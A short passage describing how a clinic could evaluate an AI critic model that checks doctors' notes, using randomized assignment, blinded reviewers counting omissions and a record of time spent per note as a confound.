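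To test whether a critic model helps, a clinic could run it on a random half of its notes. Reviewers who had recordings of the visits but didn't know which notes the critic had checked would then count the important omissions left after the doctors signed. The clinic would also need to record how long the doctors spent on each note, because the critic could reduce omissions just by making them read more slowly.
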